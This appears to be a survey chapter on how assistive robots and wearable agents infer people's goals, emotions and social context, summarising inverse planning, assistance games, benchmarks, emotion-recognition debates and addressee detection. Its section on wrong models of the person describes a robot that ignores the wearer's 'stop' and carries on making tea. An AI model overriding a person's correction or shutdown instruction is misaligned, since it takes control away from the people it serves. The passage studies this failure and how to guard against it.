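The calculation also divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the wearer wants the teapot wrapped as a present, the robot will still report 0.80 for tea, however good its sensors are. It could set aside a prior of 0.1 for "something else" and shrink the other priors to make room. If this catch-all has likelihoods of 0.3 for the words and 0.5 for the gaze, its posterior is 0.10, and tea drops to 0.72. This makes the robot less overconfident, but it still cannot infer that the wearer wants wrapping paper.

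*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) points out that earlier work on inverse planning typically considers a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. Its system writes each candidate goal as a short Python program, which can specify the order of steps and limits on where things go. This format would suit a goal such as "warm the pot before the tea goes in, and keep it away from the edge".

Baker and colleagues' maze model is also limited because it assumes the person can see everything relevant. Suppose the wearer opens a cupboard that contains no tea. If the robot assumes the wearer knows where everything is, it will treat this as a pointless detour and as evidence against wanting tea, when it is evidence for that goal if the wearer wrongly thinks the tea is there. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that infers beliefs and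 goals together. The method represents a person's belief as probabilities for where each object might be, and updates them as the person looks inside containers. However, the hypotheses multiply, so three goals and four possible places for the tea already make 12 combinations.

### Assistance games

Inverse planning treats the person as someone to observe, but a user who knows that the robot is trying to help can make their goal easier to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

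The shared reward keeps the robot from simply copying the goals it observes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that sees a person go for coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for the person rather than to want coffee for itself.

The game also changes how the person should behave. Ordinary inverse planning assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best way to teach a robot. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would, if working alone, make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if alone would infer a clear preference from the two paperclips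 and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own turn but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

At the counter, the wearer might tip the teapot toward the robot to show that it is empty. This helps get the tea made only if the robot is watching, so a model that assumes the person acts efficiently and alone cannot explain it well. An assistance game can explain it as a message to the robot. In Liu and colleagues' tests of IntenBot, people adapted to the robot's misunderstandings by aiming their gestures more carefully after a failure.

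The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let the person stop or correct it. The same researchers developed this argument in later work about a robot with an off switch. Suppose a pot of tea is worth 10 to the wearer if they want it and −20 if they don't, because of the waste and delay. If the probability that they want tea is 0.80, making it immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot first says what it is about to do, and the wearer stops it whenever tea is the wrong choice, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The gain of 4 comes entirely from the 0.2 probability that the robot is wrong. If the robot were certain of the goal, letting the wearer intervene would not raise the expected value. Whether 0.80 is high enough to act on without checking also depends on how much the interruption would bother the wearer.

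### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

The main objection is that this benefit disappears if the robot has a wrong model of the person. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a programming error in the robot's model could remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

In the teapot example, suppose double counting has raised the robot's probability that the wearer wants tea to 0.99, when the wearer actually wants the pot wrapped. The wearer says "stop". The robot's model assigns a 5% chance that someone who wants tea will say "stop" by mistake, and a 100% chance that someone who doesn't want tea will say it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tea falls only to 0.83. With the values above, carrying on still has a positive expected value, so the robot makes the tea, following the theory correctly but ignoring a clear instruction. If it had started from the correctly calculated 0.80,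 the same "stop" would have cut the probability to 0.17 and the robot would have halted.

One reply is to give the robot a more realistic model of human error and make it uncertain about that model. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. The robot can interpret a correction properly only if it has a good idea of how people make mistakes. For instance, if people say "stop" by accident only once in a thousand times, the overconfident robot's probability for tea drops from 0.99 to 0.09, and it stops.

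The reply works only if one of the models the robot considers is close to the truth. Designers therefore have good reason to add a rule that does not depend on the inference, such as halting whenever the wearer says "stop". This protects the wearer when the inference is wrong, but only if they notice the mistake in time.

Assistance games have also been hard to scale up. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used around ten or fewer possible goals, often unrealistic ones such as collecting gemstones in a small grid world. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals, which is far closer to the variety of real requests, but the designers still have to define the space of goals in advance.

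### Letting a model propose the goals

A large vision-language model can propose possible goals in ordinary language after seeing the scene, so it does not need a fixed list. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first watches a video, reads a question about the person's intention and proposes several goals. The second scores up to five of these against the video and picks the best one. Like the Bayesian method, this compares competing explanations, but the second model scores them directly, without separate priors and likelihoods that a designer could inspect.

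Rahimi and colleagues trained and tested IntentVLM on IntentQA, a collection of videos with questions about why people did something or what they will do next. It chose the right answer for 85% of the test questions, compared with 78% for people and 58% for the best earlier system.

In that test, however, the dataset supplied five possible answers, so it measured only how well a system chooses an answer, not whether it can propose one. The options also make the right answer much easier to guess. Blind GPT, a baseline that answers without the video, got 52%, whereas random guessing would get 20%.

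Rahimi and colleagues then removed the options and measured how closely each system's own answer resembled the reference answer. On the test set, IntentVLM scored lower than an untrained model with 4 billion parameters on all four measures. On similarity of meaning, it scored 34.7 out of 100 and the untrained model scored 41.0. Proposing goals and then choosing one did produce more overlap with the reference wording than training a model to answer directly. These measures are a rough guide, because a sensible goal can score low if it differs from the reference, but they provide no evidence that IntentVLM is better than people at working out goals from scratch.

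### WAGIBench: inferring goals from smart glasses

The same gap between choosing a goal and proposing one appears in a larger test for wearable assistants. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) created WAGIBench at Meta and described it in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*. It contains 29 hours of egocentric video, recorded from the wearer's point of view. In total, 348 people wearing Aria research glasses made 3,477 recordings, following 165 scripts. A script might tell the wearer to put one item in a recycling bin and hold another in front of them. The correct goal is then to look up whether the second item can be recycled.

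On multiple-choice questions with similar options, people who watched the video with sound chose the right goal 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best model. When the options were less similar, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. The comparison used 586 recordings in which the video and sound were enough to work out the goal, because people found the app data and personal histories too complex to read.

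Models did much worse when they had to write the goal themselves. On the full set of recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right but scored only 55% for its own suggestions. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, although their scoring gives half a mark for a borderline suggestion. Another language model scored the suggestions and agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Smaller models, which are easier to run on a pair of glasses, did worse still, with those of two or three billion parameters scoring 21% and 25%.

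Veerabadran and colleagues also used the benchmark to measure how much each extra signal helps. They compared models given only video with models given video and one other signal, using recordings in which that signal was relevant.

| Signal added to the video | What the model received | Example of a goal it helped to find | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A transcript of speech | Finding a chiropractor, after the wearer said they were hurt | Largest benefit |
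| App data | The contents of seven apps, such as a calendar | Looking up a particular film that the wearer planned to see | Smaller benefit; up to 12% better when the model received only the relevant entries |
| Personal history | Descriptions of up to five earlier recordings and the goal in each | Playing a relaxing audio routine at bedtime | Smaller benefit; up to 5.6% better when the model received only the relevant recording |

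Adding a relevant signal improved results by up to 35% on multiple choice and 30% on written goals. App data and history helped less because they were mostly irrelevant. Large models were fairly good at ignoring irrelevant data, but small and medium-sized ones got worse when they received every signal at once. Even a large model could focus on the wrong signal. In one case, the wearer's calendar showed a university application deadline, but there was a Christmas tree in the room and the model suggested searching for decorating ideas.

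WAGIBench is better evidence about phone assistants than about household robots, because all its goals are things an app can do, and about two-thirds are searches. Language models generated the app data. Every recording follows a script that includes a goal, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an agent would infer a goal when the person has none. The scores are also old by the standards of the field, since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and companies have since released several generations of stronger models.

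### Satori: beliefs, desires and intentions

An assistant can't work out what to do next from a single label such as "make coffee". *Satori* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays instructions on the wearer's view of the room. The assistant uses the belief-desire-intention model, which separates what people think is true, what they want to achieve and what they have committed to doing.

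Satori treats the whole task, such as making coffee, as the user's desire, and the next step, such as grinding the beans, as the intention. To estimate both, it sends camera images to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, along with a plan of the task and a record of completed steps. It also rules out steps that need an object that isn't visible in the images.

The belief part follows the theory less closely. Li and colleagues could not measure what a wearer believes, so they approximated it with the objects in view and the steps already completed. Satori could therefore detect that the teapot is empty, but it cannot represent a wearer's mistaken belief that it is full.

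In early tests, Satori identified the wearer's overall task correctly 85% of the time in common household settings. Li and colleagues judged this too low to start giving instructions automatically, so the system asks the wearer to confirm the task first. Satori later identified every task correctly on two sets of recordings, including their own. It was less accurate at predicting the next step. On one public dataset, 78% of its predictions were right, but it predicted only 63% of the steps people took, and 40% when it had to predict three seconds further ahead.

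Li and colleagues then asked 16 people to do four tasks, including making coffee and arranging flowers. The participants alternated between Satori and a system with instructions that professional designers had created and a human operator triggered at the right moments. Overall, they rated Satori at least as highly as the designers' version, and they gave it 6.5 out of 7 for reflecting their intentions, compared with 6.0. The ratings apply to Satori with its confirmation step, so they don't show that its guesses would be good enough without that step.

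When Satori predicted the wrong step, some participants didn't press "No" but carried on in their own way until the system caught up. This is a practical problem for assistance games, which rely on the person to teach the robot. An agent that took the lack of an objection as agreement would have concluded that its wrong prediction was correct.

### Act2Intention: goals behind screen actions

A person's taps and swipes are also evidence of their goals, and software can record them more reliably than a glance. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) used phone logs from 90 people to build a system that works out what a user has been doing, predicts what they will want next and carries it out if they agree. The dataset contains 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions in 52 apps. Language models generated over four-fifths of the intentions, but all the test data came from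 real users.

The system first uses screenshots from before and after each action to describe it in words. It then divides the stream of actions into segments and names the intention behind each one. Opening a map and searching for a restaurant might form one segment, and booking a taxi the next. Extra training on the dataset raised one small model's accuracy at finding the boundaries between segments from 12% to 100%. Naming the intentions remained difficult, and the same model's descriptions had an average similarity of only 0.49 to the correct ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided sequences and found that most of the low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. For example, "order a coffee" would not tell an agent enough to order a latte with no ice.

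Predicting the next intention is a different problem, because the user has not yet done anything to reveal it. In Bayesian terms, the agent has to rely on its prior, which comes from the user's past intentions, a profile of their habits and the time of day. The best model predicted the right category of intention 54% of the time. A model given named past intentions got the category right 50% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a version trained on the raw list of actions.

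When the system had to predict the user's intention from past actions and then complete the task in an app, it succeeded 22.7% of the time. When Yan and colleagues gave it the user's true intention, success rose to 47.6%. Correct predictions could therefore roughly double its success rate, but it would still fail more than half the time because it struggles to operate the apps. The general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so newer ones may need less special training to do as well.

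## How an agent estimates emotional state

The robot can know that the wearer wants tea without knowing whether they are relaxed, or flustered because the guests have come early. Some agents therefore estimate affect, or emotional state, as well as the goal, and use the estimate to adjust how quickly they work or how much they talk.

Researchers describe affect in two main ways, one of which uses named emotions. Paul Ekman argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise certain facial expressions. *From seeing to showing* lists happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise among the basic emotions he proposed. Software built on this idea gives each emotion a probability.

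The other description places every state on a plane with two axes. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, also called activation, runs from calm to excited. A wearer in a mild hurry might be slightly toward the unpleasant end of valence and well above the middle for arousal. None of Ekman's six names fits that state, so the plane describes mild or mixed feelings better. But anger and fear are close together on the plane because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, even though an agent should respond to them differently.

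### Where the labels come from

A model learns to estimate emotional state from labelled recordings. Developers have to get the labels from people because no instrument can supply them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) cites statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments, which found no set of bodily changes that reliably accompanies any one emotion. When people are angry, for instance, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

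Researchers can hire actors to portray a chosen emotion, so that the label is known in advance. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of professional actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. The actors used varied faces for the same emotion. Of 13 emotion categories, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. A model trained on stereotyped scowls and pouts may therefore learn expressions that even actors don't consistently use when given a detailed scenario.

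Large datasets usually get their emotion labels from outside raters, who watch or listen to a recording and judge what the person in it is feeling. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) uses one such dataset, MSP-Podcast, which has 151,654 segments of unscripted speech from 2,172 speakers.

People's own reports come closest to what they feel, but few datasets include them. El-Tawil and her co-workers knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal. Self-reports can also be inaccurate, because people can fail to notice an emotion or lack the words for it.

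Body signals can also differ from self-reports. In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), people relaxed on a virtual beach after a stressful arithmetic test. One component of heart-rate variability, which researchers associate with relaxation, rose by 44% without a beach scent and by 109% with it. But participants rated their relaxation at 7.29 out of 10 without the scent and 7.68 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who used heart-rate variability to label relaxation would have trained a model on a difference that participants barely reported.

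### Why a model trained on raters predicts raters

Training adjusts a model until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. If the developer measures closeness by squared error, the best possible model is

f(x) = E[rating | x]

which is the average rating that people would give to someone producing the signals x. More data and a bigger model bring the output closer to that average. The person's own feeling doesn't appear in the formula, so the model captures it only as far as raters do.

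El-Tawil and colleagues measured how far that is. They trained audio and text models on the podcast ratings and tested them on two other datasets. In MuSE, people gave unscripted monologues and rated their feelings straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors held conversations and rated themselves after watching the recordings. They scored agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical ratings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and falls when ratings are consistently too high or too low.

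| Dataset and scale | Outside raters against speakers | Best model against raters | Best model against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The outside raters provide a human baseline. On MuSE, the audio model whose arousal estimates agreed with the raters' at 0.48 agreed with the speakers' own ratings at only 0.03. The raters agreed with the speakers no better, so a model that copied the raters perfectly would still fail to estimate how worked up the speakers felt. For valence, the best model matched the raters at 0.35. The raters clearly outperformed the models only on valence in IEMOCAP. El-Tawil and colleagues think raters and speakers agreed more there because the actors judged themselves from a recording, much as an observer would.

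The audio model was also less accurate in a new setting. Its agreement with raters about valence fell from 0.60 on other podcasts to 0.42 on MuSE.

### From voice, face and pulse to a label

Suppose the wearer says "Can you get that ready?" quickly, with lowered brows and a raised pulse. The audio model that El-Tawil and colleagues used first turns the sound into a series of numerical vectors with WavLM, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech. It then averages the vectors over the utterance and passes the result to two small output layers, one for arousal and one for valence. Sound is the better guide to arousal, but on MuSE, models that read the transcript predicted valence more accurately.

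To estimate emotion from a face, software first codes which muscles have moved, often using the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement. For example, lowering the brows is 4, raising the cheeks is 6 and pulling up the corners of the lips is 12. The software then matches combinations of movements to emotions, such as 6 and 12 to happiness. According to Barrett and colleagues, software matched expert coders on more than 90% of movements in posed, well-lit, front-facing images. In a 2017 competition with everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. The outward-facing camera on a wearer's glasses doesn't capture the wearer's face, so this method needs a camera in the robot or the room.

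As Al Ghoul describes, software filters the watch's optical pulse signal to keep frequencies of about 40 to 220 beats a minute, cuts it into 60-second windows and puts each window on a common scale. A neural network then detects recurring shapes in the wave and gives a probability for high or low arousal. A minute is far longer than the request, so the estimate might still reflect the climb upstairs beforehand.

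If the system uses late fusion, it weighs the three outputs and might estimate the user's state as "unpleasant and highly aroused", which a designer's rule could map to "stressed".

Pulse alone is a weak guide to the emotional state of people who were not in a model's training data. Al Ghoul tested 12 network designs on 28 people and never used the same person for both training and testing. Accuracy in telling high from low levels of arousal, valence and relaxation ranged from 61% to 71%. The most accurate arousal model recognised high arousal better than low, scoring 0.68 and 0.47 on a measure that combines missed cases with false ones. Newer architectures did not consistently beat a simple convolutional network, which Al Ghoul attributes partly to the small amount of data.

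### Models that take in the whole scene

Many multimodal models from 2025 and 2026 skip the separate stages. They take in video frames, sound and words as tokens and write a label or a sentence, such as "hurried and slightly irritated, perhaps because guests are arriving". These models may not need special training in emotion. El-Tawil and colleagues gave an open language model, gpt-oss-20B, only the MuSE transcripts and no worked examples. Its agreement with speakers about valence was 0.34, almost the same as that of the best model the team had trained.

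A model that sees the whole scene can use context, such as guests in the doorway, as well as facial cues, such as lowered brows. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested this with people taking objects from a robot. In one study, a vision-language model's descriptions of their emotions had an average similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers. In a second study, similarity to the participants' own reports was 0.693. The two studies had different participants, who reported their feelings only after the handover, so the method may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is in the same direction as in the speech results.

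Newer benchmarks cover more situations, but many reuse labels from older datasets. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists MME-Emotion, which has 6,500 questions about sound, video and text. MME-Emotion draws on IEMOCAP, MELD (scenes from the sitcom *Friends*) and DFEW (film clips). A model that scores high on such material interprets performances much as an audience does. Two other benchmarks, MultiEmo-Bench for images and VoxEmo for speech, let a system answer with a spread of emotions. This suits cases where raters disagree, such as when some see anger in a face and others see concentration, because a single label would hide the disagreement.

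*E³mo-Bench* (2026) covers both expressed emotion, which a person shows, and evoked emotion, which a picture or clip produces in its viewers. An agent can easily confuse the two. If someone wearing a camera watches a sad film, the camera records the actors crying, and the agent may attribute their emotion to the wearer.

### The dispute over facial expressions

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that a distinctive set of facial movements reveals each emotion. They concluded that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face.

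The first of their three arguments is that people don't reliably make the expected facial expression when they feel an emotion. They cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31.

The second is specificity, meaning whether an expression appears only with the emotion it is supposed to signal. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and they can produce the raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes that supposedly mark a truly happy smile when they are not happy. Context also changes what emotion observers see in a face. *Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of Serena Williams celebrating her 2008 win over her sister Venus. In a close-up of her face alone, she seems to be distressed or enraged.

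The third concerns whether results carry over to other cultures and situations. Much of the older evidence for universal expressions came from tests in which people matched a face to one of a few emotion words. They couldn't answer "puzzled" or "in pain", which inflated agreement. When the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, chose their own words, they called 65% of scowling faces angry, but they often called frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping faces angry too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea took a wide-eyed gasp, supposedly the expression of fear, as a threat to attack.

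Defenders of basic emotion theory reply that each emotion has a core expression, which people suppress, exaggerate or adapt to local custom. This could explain almost any result unless the theory specifies beforehand when people will alter the expression.

A better approach is to collect far more data. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded thousands of natural reactions by people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 videos. People reported at least 21 kinds of emotional experience, and their facial movements very accurately predicted the average experience reported for each video. The movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures.

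This is good evidence that faces carry shared information about emotion, but an average over many faces is much easier to interpret than one face. Suppose one viewer's expression correlates at r with the feeling that a video evokes, and each viewer's remaining variation is independent of everyone else's. The average expression of n viewers then correlates with the feeling at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

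When the correlation for individual viewers is 0.31, the correlation for the average of 20 viewers is 0.82, so Barrett's weak correlation and the strong results for averages can both be true. The robot in the kitchen can't average across people because it has only the wearer's face, and the same study found large differences between individuals. But some of those differences arose because people felt differently about the same video, which an agent would want to know.

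*Beyond Valence and Arousal* argues that facial patterns reveal more than valence and arousal, and that sensitive cameras and better statistics might find patterns too faint for people to notice. It accepts that when people from remote societies label faces in their own words, they agree with other cultures only about valence and arousal. An agent could rely on a faint pattern only if the pattern also held for new people in new situations.

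Engineers instead respond to Barrett by adding context. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* acknowledges that facial expressions match feelings only moderately at best, but predicts that spontaneous reactions to real products will be more informative than abstract laboratory tasks. In the most striking recent example, El-Tawil and colleagues sorted speech recordings by how much the content mattered to the speaker. The agreement between gpt-oss-20B and the MuSE speakers about valence reached 0.80 for the most significant content and was near zero for the least. However, gpt-oss-20B had also assigned the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors. Some recordings may just have been easier for the model to interpret.

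Another approach is to calibrate the agent to one person, so that it learns, for example, that this wearer scowls when measuring tea. The app in *Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students* (2025) lets students report stressful moments on a watch and respond when its algorithm detects one. Their answers could serve as personal labels. Calibration can correct for stable habits, but Barrett found that the same person expresses the same emotion differently from one situation to the next. Calibration helps less with that variation unless the labels cover many situations.

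None of these results overturns the 2019 conclusion about inferring emotion from facial movements. The vision-language model did well at matching observers, and the strong valence scores came from words. The results do suggest that an agent could avoid the problem when it can hear what someone says about something they care about. The theoretical argument was still going when Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, responded to an attempt to reconcile their account with basic emotion theory.

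### Differences between groups of people

A detector can be less accurate for some groups than for others. The study of 2,185 videos found that many expressions were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe. A detector with a threshold set for American smiles could miss amusement in Japanese users, even if a smile means the same thing in both countries.

Raters can pass on their prejudices too. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial face-analysis services and found that both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. More training data from the same raters would not remove this bias, because the model would learn the raters' average judgement more exactly. Comparing the model's output with self-reports from each group would at least reveal the bias.

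### Why most distress alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the state it looks for is rare. Suppose a distress detector has 90% sensitivity, so it catches 90% of distressed moments, and 90% specificity, so it stays silent in 90% of the others. The wearer is distressed in 2% of moments. Out of 10,000 moments:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
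| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms, about 16%, are correct. An agent that checked once a minute for 16 waking hours would raise about 94 false alarms and 17 correct ones a day.

This is Bayes' rule again, with distress as the hypothesis and the alarm as the evidence. An alarm is nine times as likely in a distressed moment as in any other, so it raises the odds of distress from 2:98 to 18:98. If 30% of moments involved distress, as they might on a crisis line, 79% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Designers can gain a lot by reducing false alarms. In the kitchen, raising specificity to 99% would make 65% of the alarms right, even if the detector caught no more distress.

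Real detectors may do much worse. If sensitivity and specificity were both 70%, close to the best accuracy in Al Ghoul's pulse tests, fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct. For faces, Barrett and colleagues note that most published studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion it is supposed to show, so this percentage often can't be calculated.

### UbiMyTherapist

UbiMyTherapist, short for "You Be My Therapist", is a University of Ottawa prototype that uses an estimate of the user's emotion in conversation. The university's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes a system that picks up emotional cues from heart-rate variability, tone of voice or written text and can offer support before the user asks. The prototype in Al Ghoul's thesis takes typed messages and is designed to estimate emotion from a smartwatch's pulse signal.

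The system stores each estimate with a time stamp. When someone writes that they have lost a friend and feel low, a coordinating program fetches a summary of their recent emotional states, for example that the past week was mostly stressful. It adds their medical and personal history and relevant passages from a textbook on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. GPT-4o uses all of this to write a reply. Because the estimate serves as background for the conversation, a single wrong reading would probably matter less than it would in an alarm system.

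Al Ghoul compared four versions in a study with 24 volunteers. Each volunteer role-played one of three fictional people: a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. Five mental health professionals also rated transcripts from three of the volunteers. All scores are out of 5.

| Version | Empathy, rated by volunteers | Overall score from professionals |
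|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.82 |
| With instructions and textbook passages | 4.04 | 3.66 |
| With instructions, passages, personal history and emotion records | 4.58 | 4.02 |

The full version came first with both groups, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant among the volunteers. But the largest improvement came from the written instructions, which involve no sensing. The last step added personal history and emotion records together, so the emotion records may have contributed little or nothing to the improvement at that step. Al Ghoul also simulated those records, writing them to fit the fictional characters, because the volunteers' own pulses would not have reflected a bereavement they were only acting out. The University of Ottawa quotes Al Ghoul as saying the results confirmed the value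 of "real-time emotional context", but this study could not test that.

The order of the sessions may also have helped the full version. Two-thirds of the volunteers used it last, after three less personal systems, and nobody used it first. The volunteers also had to enter a username for it, so they could tell it was the personalised one.

The professionals disagreed about whether they wanted such data from their clients. Some thought it could reveal what triggers a client's stress between sessions. Others worried that clients would feel measured, or that noisy readings would distract from what the client wanted to discuss.

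### Whether adapting to emotion helps people

Ratings of empathy show that people liked a conversation, but not that they felt better the following week. Al Ghoul's study could not have shown such an improvement because the problems in it were fictional. The university team plans to add live support triggered by the watch but has not yet done so.

Sidney D'Mello and colleagues built a version of the tutoring program AutoTutor that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from students' dialogue, posture and faces, and adjusted its responses accordingly. In an experiment published in 2010, students who knew little about the subject learned more from this version than from the ordinary one. Students who already knew more did not get the same benefit. The warmer replies could also have caused the improvement, whether or not the program detected the right emotion.

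Researchers could separate those explanations by giving two groups the same agent and style of reply, but supplying one group's agent with someone else's emotion records. If both groups did equally well, the emotion estimates would have added nothing. UbiMyTherapist would need few changes for this test because it already stores emotion records and the user's history in separate databases.

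## How an agent reads the social setting

The robot in the kitchen may correctly infer that the wearer wants tea and feels flustered, but it would still be a mistake to say "You seem stressed, shall I hurry?" while a guest is sitting at the counter. To avoid this, the agent needs to know who is present, what they are doing, who is talking to whom, whether it can speak without intruding, and what it may say in front of each person.

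### Who is speaking, and to whom

When the wearer is alone, "Can you get that ready?" is almost certainly a request to the robot. Once the wearer's sister arrives, it could be a request to her. Researchers call the problem of working out who is being spoken to addressee detection. The wearer's gaze is little help here, because a glance at the teapot shows what "that" means but not who is being asked.

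*BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model benefits from better sensing, using 9,498 utterances from recorded meetings and from conversations filmed through augmented-reality glasses. An array of microphones measured the direction of each voice, and software marked that direction on the images before a vision-language model saw them. The model then named the right speaker 74% of the time, up from 54% with images alone. When the mark came from a different utterance, accuracy on the meetings fell to about 35%, so the improvement depended on the direction.

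Accuracy in identifying the person spoken to improved by only about two percentage points, and no method got much above 60%. A transcript alone worked as well as the images. The main difficulty was telling a remark to one person from a remark to the whole group. Predictions based on wording, turn-taking and gaze were right only 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For remarks to one person, a simple rule picked the right listener 79% of the time, even though speakers looked at that listener in only 45% of cases.

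A household robot mainly needs to know whether a remark is meant for it. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, generated 40 conversations in which two simulated people share a virtual room with an agent. Some remarks, such as "What time does that place close?", could have been meant for either listener. On these, the open model Qwen3.6 did little better than chance when it was not told which way the speaker was facing. Telling it raised its accuracy from 56% to 99.5% when the speaker faced the intended listener, but lowered it from 55% to 9.2% when the speaker faced the other one. Warning the model that people sometimes look away raised the 9.2% only to 18.3%.

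The 9.2% result is less bad than it looks, because the researchers deliberately removed any clue from the wording and left the model no better evidence than the direction the speaker faced. In real rooms, relying on that direction would cause errors, because people often look elsewhere while they talk to someone. Noisy gaze estimates can also reduce accuracy. Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), in which GPT-4o identified the addressee in three-person conversations 80.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%, and adding gaze estimated from video lowered the model's score to 75.2%. A wake phrase such as "Hey Meta" avoids most of these problems.

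### What the agent may say in front of whom

An agent that serves a household has information about each person that the others may not have. If a robot tells a guest that it is making decaffeinated tea because a resident's wearable sensor has shown a high pulse, the guest learns something about the resident's health.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave each simulated person a profile of eight facts, four of which came up in conversation. One person then asked the agent about the other. When Qwen3.6 had only the asker's profile, 3.3% of its answers contained a fact the other person had not mentioned, presumably by coincidence. When it had both profiles, 45.3% did. For example, when Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time, the model said Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television, neither of which had come up. Having both profiles also made the answers more useful, with 56.2%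 including a fact about the right person, up from 14.5%.

The researchers then tried adding instructions about privacy.

| Instruction | Answers that gave away an unmentioned fact | Answers that used a fact already mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what people have said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential; say you don't know | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The first column covers questions about unmentioned facts, and the second covers questions whose answers were already public. The strictest instruction prevented most disclosures, but the model also refused to repeat things that everyone had heard. An unmentioned fact is not always a secret, so the percentages overstate the harm. Still, withholding a medical detail from the model while guests are present would protect it better than an instruction.

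### Sensible Agent: what to offer and how

An agent can also offer help tactlessly. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and testing of the prototype mentioned earlier, Google and the University of Maryland's assistant for augmented-reality headsets.

In an initial one-hour workshop with 12 people at Google, nine wanted unprompted help with predictable routines, such as starting music on the bus, and six wanted it where talking to a device would be awkward. Ten suggested replying with hand gestures, which don't work well when the hands are busy.

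Forty people read descriptions of everyday scenes and wrote what they would want an agent to do. The 48 scenes were variations on six activities, including cooking, reading a menu and visiting a museum. Each person responded to 24 scenes, and 937 of the 960 responses asked for some help. People chose a list of options 42% of the time, a yes-or-no question 36% of the time and a small icon 22% of the time. They chose icons 40% of the time in socially sensitive scenes, and yes-or-no questions 48% of the time under time pressure. Few people chose the same format in every variation of an activity, so a fixed personal setting would often be wrong.

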